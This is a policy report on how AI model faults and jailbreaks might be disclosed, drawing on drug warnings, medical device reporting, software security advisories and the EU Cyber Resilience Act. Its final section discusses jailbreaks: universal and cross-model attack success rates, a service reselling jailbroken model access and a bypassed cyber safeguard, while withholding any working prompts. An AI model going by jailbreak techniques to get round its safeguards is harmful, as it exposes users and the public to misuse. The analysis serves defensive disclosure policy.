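How a regulator delivers a warning seems to matter. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) used records from 87 Scottish general practices to compare two British warnings about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. In 2004 the regulator wrote directly to doctors with specific advice about two named drugs, and prescribing dropped at once. A more general warning in 2009 preceded a slower decline. In the Spanish region of Valencia,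 a national warning about fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, had no lasting effect on its use for pain unrelated to cancer. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* found that prescribing fell more steadily when the region made doctors complete extra steps to prescribe the drug, and gradually rose again when the region dropped that requirement.

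A register entry that only describes an AI fault might therefore change little. The bank put off the work even though the letter gave it a specific instruction.

### The antidepressant warnings

The best-known case of over-warning concerns antidepressants for young people. In October 2003, the FDA warned that the drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. It required a boxed warning in January 2005 and extended it to young adults up to 24 in May 2007, according to The Hospitalist. The FDA's evidence came from 24 short trials with about 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to keep treating depression but watch young patients more closely.

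In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Christine Lu and colleagues tracked antidepressant use and suicidal behavior after the warnings, using records from 11 American health insurance plans that covered about 1.1 million adolescents. In the second year after the warnings, adolescents' antidepressant use was 31% below the level that earlier trends predicted. Poisonings with psychotropic drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% above the predicted level. Suicide deaths did not change measurably.

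Catherine Barber and two colleagues at Harvard replied that the stand-in was poor because it misses most suicide attempts and includes some accidents. They also pointed to other national data that showed no such increase. Lu and colleagues had chosen the measure because medical records often don't show whether a poisoning was intentional, and earlier research suggested that most poisonings of this type were deliberate. In 2020 some of the same researchers used national death records to estimate that almost 6,000 more young people had died by suicide by 2010 than expected from earlier trends. That study had no comparison group of young people unaffected by the warnings, so it could not rule out other causes, such as the recession that began in late 2007.

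The most recent review, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), supports the critics of the warnings. It found 34 studies and relied on the 11 that met its standards for research design. These pointed to less mental health care and more psychotropic poisonings and suicide deaths, KTVZ reports. Soumerai concluded that the warnings "may result in more harms than benefits", in a statement quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. Only one study had looked at whether doctors monitored patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warnings. Soumerai and Lu, who both worked on the review, had also worked on the 2014 and 2020 studies, so the review is not an independent check on those findings.

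Glen Spielmans and colleagues defended the boxed warning in 2020, arguing that randomised trials show a real increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour and that population-wide trends are much weaker evidence. They are right about the quality of the evidence, but the trials tested the drugs, not the warning. A warning about a real risk could still do more harm than good if it frightened enough families away from treatment. The studies show fairly convincingly that treatment fell, but it is still in doubt whether more young people died as a result.

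### Too many warnings

Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, is a clearer example of a warning that went too far. The FDA began warning about psychiatric side effects in 2007 and required a boxed warning in 2009. It removed the box in 2016, after a trial with about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric problems. In the meantime, use fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*. Some people who would otherwise have taken the drug presumably kept smoking, though the study could not fully separate the FDA's influence from other causes.

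In both cases people reacted too strongly to one prominent warning. The other worry, that people will ignore all warnings if there are too many, needs different evidence. In *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006), the FDA acknowledged that labels had become so long and complex that doctors struggled to find the most critical information. It responded by adding the Highlights and kept the full list. Jon Duke and colleagues later counted an average of about 70 side effects per label across 5,602 labels. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts that pop up when they prescribe by computer. Some of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often sensible, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

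This is a good reason not to notify every end user of every AI failure, but a weaker reason to keep failures off a register that people consult only when they have a question. Overreaction would also do less harm with some products than with others. A client who stops trusting the fee chatbot can phone the bank, while a patient who gives up a useful medical chatbot may have nobody else to ask.

### Device reports the public could not see

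Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which normally puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. From the late 1990s, a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-understood problems instead of individual reports. The FDA kept these summaries out of MAUDE. The programme had the reasonable aim of sparing manufacturers and the FDA from processing thousands of nearly identical reports and giving the agency's reviewers more time to look for new problems.

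In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. Some involved surgical staplers, which surgeons use to cut and seal tissue. For 2016, MAUDE contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1% of the total. Robert Califf, who had led the FDA until January 2017, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

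The FDA had already started to tighten the rules. From 2017 it made participating companies file a public report giving the number of events in each summary. After the news coverage it ended the programme, and in June 2019 it released the old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents since 1999. It also placed staplers under stricter regulation in 2021. Manufacturers can still summarise many malfunctions under a newer programme, but the summaries go into MAUDE, and they must report deaths and serious injuries individually.

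Many of the 5.7 million incidents were malfunctions that hurt nobody, and a report does not prove that the device was at fault. Nobody could work out a failure rate from the reports without also knowing how many staplers surgeons had used. Even so, a surgeon choosing between two staplers would have wanted to know about 10,000 malfunctions. The problems qualified for the programme because the FDA and the manufacturers already understood them well, but surgeons did not have the same information.

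A law could go wrong in the same way if it made AI developers send private notices to a regulator but didn't require the regulator to release them. The most common failures would be the most likely to go unpublished, because officials would have read about them so often. The newer device programme is a better model for handling large numbers of reports. A developer could publish one entry for the misread fee table and update the number of confirmed cases every quarter.

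### What would work for AI models

Drug regulation depends on a product that stays the same. Semaglutide is the same molecule now as it was in 2024, so the FDA could combine evidence from years of trials. An AI developer may replace a model several times in 28 months, the time between the first NAION study and the FDA's decision, and would have to repeat its tests after each update to keep a warning accurate.

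The FDA also approves a drug before anyone can sell it, which gives the agency trial data, a document to amend and the power to withdraw approval. AI models go through no equivalent process. A system card could serve as the document if the law required developers to keep it current, with a dated list of recent changes at the top. A regulator would not need to approve the model for this to work. It might not need to approve each new entry either, because a developer could publish first and correct the wording later if the regulator objected, as in the fast route for drug warnings.

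Evidence about a model is also much easier to collect than evidence about a drug. The FDA needed records from more than 130,000 people to study a rare eye condition. A developer that suspects its model misreads long tables can test it on 10,000 questions in a day. At an error rate of one in 200, it should see about 50 mistakes, so a delay of 28 months would be hard to justify.

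## Security advisories

A published notice about a software security flaw, unlike one about a loose ignition switch, may be very useful to people who want to do harm. Software companies publish many security notices anyway, usually through a process called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, a few people who can help learn of it under an embargo, and the public learns of it once a fix is ready.

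### From private report to public advisory

React is a free toolkit, originally from Meta, that programmers use to build websites. On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in it through Meta's reward programme for people who find security problems. The flaw could let a stranger run commands on a website's server without logging in. Meta's security staff confirmed the flaw the next day. By 1 December the React team had written a fix and had begun working with companies that host other people's websites. The team published the fix and an advisory on 3 December, four days after the report.

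The early notice let hosts protect sites whose owners knew nothing about the flaw. Vercel's *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* describes how Vercel, one of these hosts, wrote filtering rules, applied them free of charge to every site it hosted, and helped the React team advise the largest providers of similar filters. Vercel also told site owners not to rely on its rules and to install the fix immediately.

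The advisory gave the flaw a CVE number, listed the affected versions and assigned a severity score of 10 out of 10. The score comes from a standard formula based on how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage could follow. It helps administrators decide how soon to install a fix, but it doesn't account for their own situation. For example, a site that didn't use the affected part of React had nothing to fix.

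Many site owners had never chosen React. They used Next.js, a framework that contains it, much as the bank's clients use a model they may never have heard of. Next.js at first had its own CVE number for the flaw. GCVE, a public database of flaws, lists that number as rejected and directs readers to React's entry, so an owner who knows only the name Next.js can still find the right notice.

According to Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, the first announcement left out the technical details, which were to follow once the fix had spread. The delay gave site owners very little extra time. Help Net Security's *Max-severity vulnerability in React, Node.js patched, update ASAP (CVE-2025-55182)* mentions no known attacks at the time of the announcement, but Amazon's security staff saw attempts within hours. By 5 December working attack code was public, according to Tesorion's *Vulnerability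 in React Server Components and Next.js* (2025). Criminals later used the flaw in ransomware attacks, and the US government gave federal agencies until 12 December to deal with it.

Publication almost certainly brought some of these attacks forward. But the React team had little choice, because React's code is public and anyone could have read the fix. The team followed the same stages for two less serious flaws that researchers reported on 3 and 4 December. It confirmed both on 6 December, told hosting companies on the 8th and told everyone else on the 11th (React, 2025).

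### Why the advisory is public

The React team could not have told only its customers, because React is free and nobody has a list of its users. Companies that sell software do have customer lists, but most of them still publish advisories. In an article for LSE Business Review, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, who study the effects of disclosure, give four reasons why secrecy tends to fail: no clear line separates people who should know from people who shouldn't, a secret is hard to keep once anyone has been told, fixes take a long time to reach every system, and some attackers may already have found the flaw themselves.

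The fix can also reveal the flaw, because anyone who receives it can compare the old and new versions of the software and work out what changed. Once thousands of customers have received the fix, not publishing the flaw mostly hides it from people who are deciding how urgently to install the fix.

Some suppliers publish only part of what they tell customers. SAP, the German maker of business software, publishes a monthly list of flaws with their CVE numbers, titles and severity scores, but readers need a customer login to see the full notes, which include instructions for fixing them. An AI developer could do something similar with jailbreaks. However, a fix can usually remove a software flaw and is less likely to remove a jailbreak, which affects how long the details need to stay private.

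The case for a public advisory is weaker when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft made this argument when it declined to announce the gaps in Copilot's audit log. AI developers could often make it too, because they run most commercial models on their own servers. But the bank in the earlier example had to change its chatbot before its clients were safe, so a developer's control of the model doesn't always make an advisory unnecessary.

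Embargoes need an end date, or a supplier could postpone the fix indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, funded by the US government, has passed reports between finders and suppliers since 1988. It normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing the supplier, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. Companies that build on the product then know to expect a fix, and a slow supplier is easier to spot.

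### What publication does to fixes and attacks

The best-known evidence that publicity speeds up fixes comes from a 2010 article by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to see how long suppliers took to release fixes in the early 2000s. On any given day, a supplier that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public. Suppose the daily chance of a fix is 1% for a secret flaw and 2.5% for a public one. The chance of a fix within 30 days is then 26% for the secret flaw and 53% for the public one. Arora and his colleagues also found that suppliers fixed severe flaws faster, and that open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code.

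A simple plot of related data seems to contradict this. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted data that the same four researchers had made available and found no sign that public disclosure led to quicker fixes. But finders may be more likely to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and suppliers have good reason to fix those first. A plot that doesn't separate flaws by severity could therefore make private reporting look faster than it is. The 2010 analysis adjusted for severity, so it deserves more weight, though it didn't randomly assign flaws to private or public disclosure.

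*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives a theoretical reason to expect the effect. It models a supplier that chooses when to release a fix and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The supplier pays for the fix but bears only part of the harm from attacks, so it typically takes longer than would be best for society. The public body can speed up the fix by shortening the secret period. A developer working on the misread fee table is in much the same position, because the bank's clients bear most of the harm from delay.

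Publicity also speeds up attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems in 2006 and 2007 at 960 firms, all clients of one security company. They compared flaws that the finder had announced to everyone at once ("full disclosure") with flaws that the finder had first reported privately ("limited disclosure"). They used separate statistical models for how attacks spread from firm to firm, the daily risk that a firm would suffer its first attack, and the number of attacks.

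After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and the risk of a first attack was higher. These effects were stronger when many other flaws were being reported, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. Yet the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner. The researchers think defenders acted faster once they knew about the flaws, and attackers moved on when their methods stopped working. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of 960 firms, had found a slight fall in the total.

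The same number of attacks may do more harm if they come earlier and reach more firms, because more of them could hit a firm that has not yet prepared. All 960 firms were paying a specialist to watch their networks, and a small business without one might fare considerably worse. Ransbotham and Mitra decline to conclude that either method is better.

The study's results help show when to publish, but they provide little evidence on whether to publish at all, because flaws in both groups ended up in the US government's public database of vulnerabilities. The study therefore supports a short embargo while a supplier prepares a fix, but it doesn't support telling customers and never telling the public.

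### Selling early notice

In 2001 CERT began sharing early warnings with members of the Internet Security Alliance, a new industry group. Companies would pay between $2,500 and $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, and would generally hear about threats 45 days before the public, according to InternetNews' *Groups*. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* gives a top fee of $50,000 and adds that CERT would not collect the money directly. *Cashing in on Vaporware*, a hostile commentary, quotes a news report that CERT was already giving confidential early warnings to the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government.

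Levy (2001), who moderated a widely read mailing list on security flaws, objected that such a group becomes more likely to leak as it grows. He pointed out that an attacker with a business name, a P.O. box and a website could in theory join for $2,500. Computer Crime Research Center (2003) reports that Jeff Carpenter, a manager at CERT, replied to such criticism that members had to sign a "strong nondisclosure form" and could use the information only to protect their own systems.

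Because of the arrangement, CERT lost the trust of some of the people who reported flaws to it. David Litchfield, whose company NGSS looked for security flaws, discovered that CERT had passed on his reports before fixes were available. In InternetNews' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*, he vows to send CERT nothing more until it promises in writing not to give its paying sponsors early access. Carpenter said it was public knowledge that CERT shared information before publication. Another company, Internet Security Systems, decided to give CERT only two days' notice. CERT's public warnings depended on these reports, so selling early access risked leaving everyone with less information, including the sponsors who paid for it.

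In March 2003 someone using the name "hack4life" posted several of CERT's confidential drafts on a public mailing list. CERT had been sending drafts to the software companies concerned as well as to paying members, so the leak may not have come from a paying member.

eWeek's *Shame on Those Charging for Early-Warning Systems* accepts early notice for hospitals in an epidemic, or for the companies that run the internet's main connections, but objects to selling it to whoever can pay. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, make a more formal version of this objection. They compare a free public advisory with a company that pays people for flaws and warns only its subscribers. Firms such as iDefense were already doing this.

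In their model, an honest finder and a hacker race to discover the same flaw. Each has a basic chance γ of finding it without trying, and effort adds α to the finder's chance and β to the hacker's. The finder finds the flaw first with probability (α + γ)(1 − (β + γ)/2). Paying the finder increases α and discourages the hacker, who is now less likely to win. This is the main benefit of the market. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack, and they subscribe if the loss they expect to avoid is greater than the fee.

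A subscription becomes more valuable when people without one get hurt, so a company that cares only about profit protects its subscribers and then leaks the flaw. At the most profitable fee, only a third of users subscribe. The model's formulas imply that even when the honest finder wins, users as a group still bear about 74% of the loss they would have suffered if the hacker had attacked everybody, with about 30% coming from attacks on non-subscribers and 44% from fees. A free public advisory would have reduced the loss in that case to zero.

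Users almost always do worse under this kind of private market than with a free advisory, even though the market finds more flaws. Banning leaks improves the market's results, but it then does better than the free advisory only under certain conditions. A public body that pays finders and warns everyone does better than the private market in every case.

Kannan and Telang had no data on actual sellers, and the leak follows from their assumption that the seller pursues profit without legal liability. This part of their argument doesn't apply to private notices, because an AI developer has little to gain from leaking faults in its own product. Their point about exclusion still applies, because if developers offered prompt warnings only with their most expensive support contracts, a small lender might learn of the misread fee table long after a large bank did.

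### Microsoft's partner programme

Early notice can also leak when it is free. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given selected security companies advance details of flaws so that their products can block attacks as soon as a fix comes out. The details have sometimes included sample attack code. The program's purpose is easier to defend than that of CERT's paid scheme, because each partner uses the information to protect many customers who never see it.

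In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents at work. The attacks affected only customers who ran SharePoint on their own servers. Cyber Security News reports that the security firm Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems and the US Department of Energy was among the victims. Microsoft linked attacks to groups based in China, one of which was using the flaws to spread ransomware.

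The timing of the attacks cast suspicion on the partner programme. Microsoft had notified partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws for the security company Trend Micro. ProPublica reports that Microsoft found attacks had begun as early as 7 July, a day before it released its fix. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Childs told Reuters the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in the partner programme had used the information to create the attacks.

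Childs may well be right, but his evidence is circumstantial. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint in May at a contest in Berlin that Childs's organisation ran, so its staff also knew the details. ProPublica reported that engineers in China helped maintain this version of SharePoint, but it did not establish that they had any part in the attacks.

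A leak would also explain only some of the damage. The fix of 8 July was incomplete, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency update on 20 July, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). By then, anyone who had studied the first fix could have looked for a way round it. Microsoft investigated whether its programme was the source of a leak, but does not seem to have published a finding.

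Microsoft restricted the programme anyway. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, dates the announcement to 20 August. Partners in countries that make companies report flaws to the government no longer receive sample attack code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). They get a general written description instead, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* adds that it arrives at the same time as the fix. The roughly dozen Chinese members have therefore lost the early notice that partners elsewhere still get.

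The new rule addresses a conflict that a confidentiality agreement cannot solve. Since 2021 China has required suppliers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft's critics fear that the information then reaches state hackers. In 2012 Microsoft had already expelled the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPtech for breaking its confidentiality agreement by leaking attack code from the programme.

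These were selected security specialists who had signed contracts and could lose valuable access. A popular AI model may have many thousands of business customers, most of which have less experience keeping such secrets. A developer that sent all of them a working jailbreak would have to assume attackers would soon have it too.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Coordinated disclosure developed as a custom. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, notes that companies have mostly shared information about flaws voluntarily. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has now turned part of that custom into law. It covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices, from operating systems to baby monitors. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe security incidents that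 affect their products.

*CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes a definition under which a vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in its own tests and has no evidence of an attack doesn't have to report it under this rule.

*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines for reporting to the authorities. The last row of the table comes from Article 14 of the Act itself.

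| Deadline | What the manufacturer must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning | National response team and ENISA |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General information and a first assessment | National response team and ENISA |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Final report on a vulnerability | National response team and ENISA |
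| One month after the 72-hour notification | Final report on an incident | National response team and ENISA |
| No fixed number of hours | The problem and, where necessary, what users can do about it | Affected users and, where appropriate, all users |

If a manufacturer doesn't tell its users in good time, the national response team may tell them itself. None of the AI laws described earlier offers this useful safeguard to people like the bank's clients. A developer that had to send its private notices to a regulator might behave differently if the regulator could pass them on.

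The reports are not public, although Brombach describes them as public. Under the Act, they go to the authorities through a reporting platform that ENISA says has measures to protect confidentiality. The national team that receives a report normally forwards it at once to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold. It can hold the report back in exceptional circumstances, which a separate Commission regulation specifies. The EU therefore saw a need to limit who learns of an unfixed flaw, even among public authorities.

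A broader duty takes effect on 11 December 2027. Once a security update is available, manufacturers will have to publish a description of the flaw, the products it affects, its impact and severity, and advice on dealing with it. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. The duty covers fixed flaws even if no one has exploited them, and it makes no distinction between paying customers and the public. It comes closer to a duty to publish known failures than anything in the AI Act.

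The reporting rules have little track record so far. The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to the independent guide *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). Markovic reported the launch three days later in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), but no figures on the first reports seem to be public. The deadlines in ENISA's July 2026 factsheet are the same as those in the original 2024 Act.

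The Act may not cover an AI model that businesses reach only over the internet. It applies to software sold in the EU and to online services that a manufacturer provides as a necessary part of a product. Even if the bank's app and its chatbot were covered, the misread fee table would not be reportable as an actively exploited vulnerability, because no attacker is involved. The 2027 publication rule would also do little for the bank's clients, because it applies only to security flaws, and only once there is an update to install.

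## Whether publishing known jailbreaks does more harm than good

Jailbreaks are harder to publish safely than most software flaws, because developers often can't fix them completely. Whether publication does more harm than good depends heavily on how much the developer reveals.

### The case for secrecy

Developers and testers broadly agree that no defence against jailbreaks is complete. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that designs tests for AI systems, accepts that jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented". A published jailbreak might therefore still work, with small changes, long after the developer has blocked the original text. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

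Developers can often block a particular jailbreak, though. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way past them, and three days after the release the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

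There is also recent evidence that jailbreaks can work on several companies' models. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes an automated method that succeeded in 81% of tests on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, 79.5% on Meta's Llama-3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are all old by now.

Finally, a jailbreak takes little skill to use once somebody has written it. Attacking a website usually involves running code against a particular server, but using a jailbreak may only involve pasting text into a chat window. Some people would certainly use that text to do harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

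### The case for publication

The same reports suggest that dangerous people are already learning to jailbreak models without help from developers. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes how the security firm ThreatDown found that Kriminal, a chatbot for cybercriminals, was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's model Grok. People can find the service through Google and choose from five subscription plans. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

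Attackers know some jailbreaks, but they may not know the one a developer confirmed last week. Kriminal's subscribers don't need a published jailbreak because they already pay for access. Publishing a working input would probably make more difference to curious or angry people who would not search for long.

A second argument is that businesses can't defend themselves against a weakness they haven't heard of. Suppose the developer warns the bank in the earlier example but not a small lender that uses the same model. The lender may be able to reduce the risk by changing a setting. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, tested the model Grok 4.1 Fast with its "reasoning" mode on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by about 45 percentage points. A lender that didn't know this might leave reasoning off to save money. Cisco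 wants model providers to document such effects.

The argument is weaker for end users. A jailbreak that makes the bank's chatbot write scam emails mostly threatens the people who receive them, and knowing about the jailbreak would hardly help them recognise a scam.

Publication might also push developers to fix weaknesses sooner, as it seems to do for software suppliers. For jailbreaks, the evidence is a few cases. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In December 2026, *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, relayed one side's account, in which a researcher alleged that jailbreaks of Anthropic's chatbots he had described in July still worked and that the company was not answering emails.

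Anthropic repaired the Fable 5 weakness quickly, but under pressure from a government that had forced the model offline. The government may have overreacted. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, saw Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the case suggests that news of a jailbreak can do damage if nobody knows how serious it is.

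Recent evidence suggests that complete fixes are unlikely, that some jailbreaks work on models from more than one company, and that attackers already have some of them. No study seems to have measured whether publishing a jailbreak increases misuse or speeds up repairs, so both sides have to argue those points from individual cases or by analogy with software flaws, which can usually be fixed more completely.

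### What to publish and what to hold back

A developer can publish some details of a jailbreak and withhold others. The table shows six levels of detail for a hypothetical jailbreak that makes the bank's chatbot write scam emails.

| Detail | Example | Value to businesses and the public | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | Some inputs make the model write scam emails | Businesses can watch for misuse and limit what the product does | Slight, since most attackers assume as much |
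| Its general type | A single message is enough | Businesses know what to monitor | Some, because it narrows the search |
| How often it succeeds | Three attempts in ten | Businesses can judge how urgent it is | Some, because it helps in choosing a model |
| Which versions it affects | The March and June versions | Businesses can tell whether their product is at risk | Some, for the same reason |
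| What reduces it | A stricter filter cuts success to one attempt in 100 | Businesses can act immediately | Slight |
| The working input | The text itself | Businesses can test their own products | Great, because it is ready to use |

Businesses can get most of what they need without the working jailbreak, but they cannot check the developer's claims themselves. The bank, for example, could not confirm that the stricter filter works on its own chatbot. The developer or an independent tester could run that test for the bank.

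People who favour openness still tend to support withholding exact prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want far more disclosure than developers now allow, but they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their findings at a high level after a fix or a set period. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the general types of jailbreak that succeeded but withholds the exact wording because it could give attackers "operational uplift" without a matching benefit to research. Researchers who want to repeat the work can request the full material.

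A general description still carries some risk. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into automated attacks, and acknowledges that this may make misuse easier. A research paper contains much more detail than a line in a register, but such systems will probably need less detail as models improve. For the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, a developer might reasonably leave out even the general type of failure.

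Success rates and version numbers can help an attacker pick the weakest model. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, publishes similar information anyway. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Publishing the ranking probably helps a bank choosing a supplier more than it helps an attacker, because the attacker could learn much of this by trying the models, while the bank is unlikely to run hundreds of attacks.

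A severity score could reduce the risk of overreaction. Anthropic has published a draft 0-to-4 scale for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak extends an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. Publishing a working input can raise the jailbreak's severity score, because a public technique gets full marks for discoverability while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The scale could underrate a jailbreak that criminals trade privately while the developer believes it is secret, but the developer can raise the final score for other reasons, including the lack of a near-term fix.

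### What MLCommons publishes

MLCommons has had to make these choices for a whole set of jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They sent each request in plain form and again with known jailbreak techniques applied. With the techniques, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average rise for the three smallest models was about 21 percentage points, while three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. The differences between models are tentative because the study tested so few of them and its automated judge made more errors than MLCommons wanted.

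MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model and how much worse the model does under attack. It publishes results for each kind of harm and each broad category of jailbreak only as averages over all the models. Readers can therefore learn that a named model is fairly easy to jailbreak, or that jailbreaks are fairly good at getting models to help with weapons, but not which model is most likely to help with weapons.

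MLCommons keeps the specific techniques, prompts, code and model responses private, but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues argue that publishing the attack material would make misuse easier, and that developers could train their models to resist the published prompts without making them safer in general. The second concern also applies to a developer's private notices. If a competitor blocks only the exact input in a notice, its model may look repaired when it isn't.

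MLCommons withholds each model's results by type of harm for a different reason. It can't yet calculate reliable margins of error for these results, and it does not want to publish such sensitive figures without them. It plans to release more of the results as its measurements improve. Child-safety experts advised it that publishing individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. But for weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than the average over all models.

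MLCommons has become more open since the 2025 version of the benchmark, when it did not name the models it tested. It withheld the specific attacks then too.

### How long many customers could keep a secret

A developer might prefer to give working jailbreaks to its business customers in confidence, so that they can test their own products. But one leak is enough to make a jailbreak public, because anyone who sees the text can copy it. Suppose each customer independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the text before the developer finishes its fix. The chance of at least one leak among N customers is then 1 − 0.995^N, which is about 10% for 20 customers, passes 50% at 139, and is about 92% for 500.

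The 0.5% figure is illustrative, as nobody seems to have published a real one. If each customer were a tenth as likely to leak, the chance of a leak among 500 would still be about 22%. The risk also grows over time. If the 0.5% applies to each three-month period and a lasting fix takes two years, the chance of a leak among only 20 customers rises from 10% to 55%. Secrecy is therefore least reliable for the jailbreaks that take longest to fix, which also have the strongest case for secrecy.

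The assumption that leaks by different customers are independent is doubtful. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that simpler risk models often treat variables as independent and miss the links between them. Customers may share a weak point, such as the portal where they all read the notice. Suppose half of each customer's 0.5% risk comes from a break-in at that portal and the other half from its own staff. The chance of at least one leak among 500 customers then falls from 92% to about 71%. If the portal were the only possible source of leaks, the chance would be 0.5% however many customers the developer told.

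Telling more customers can also make each one more likely to leak. A developer can investigate 20 recipients after a leak, but it would struggle to find the source among 500, so each of the 500 has less reason to be careful. Attackers can also become customers, as critics of CERT's paid warnings pointed out. If telling more people raised each customer's risk to 1%, the chance of at least one leak among 500 would be over 99%, assuming customers leak independently.

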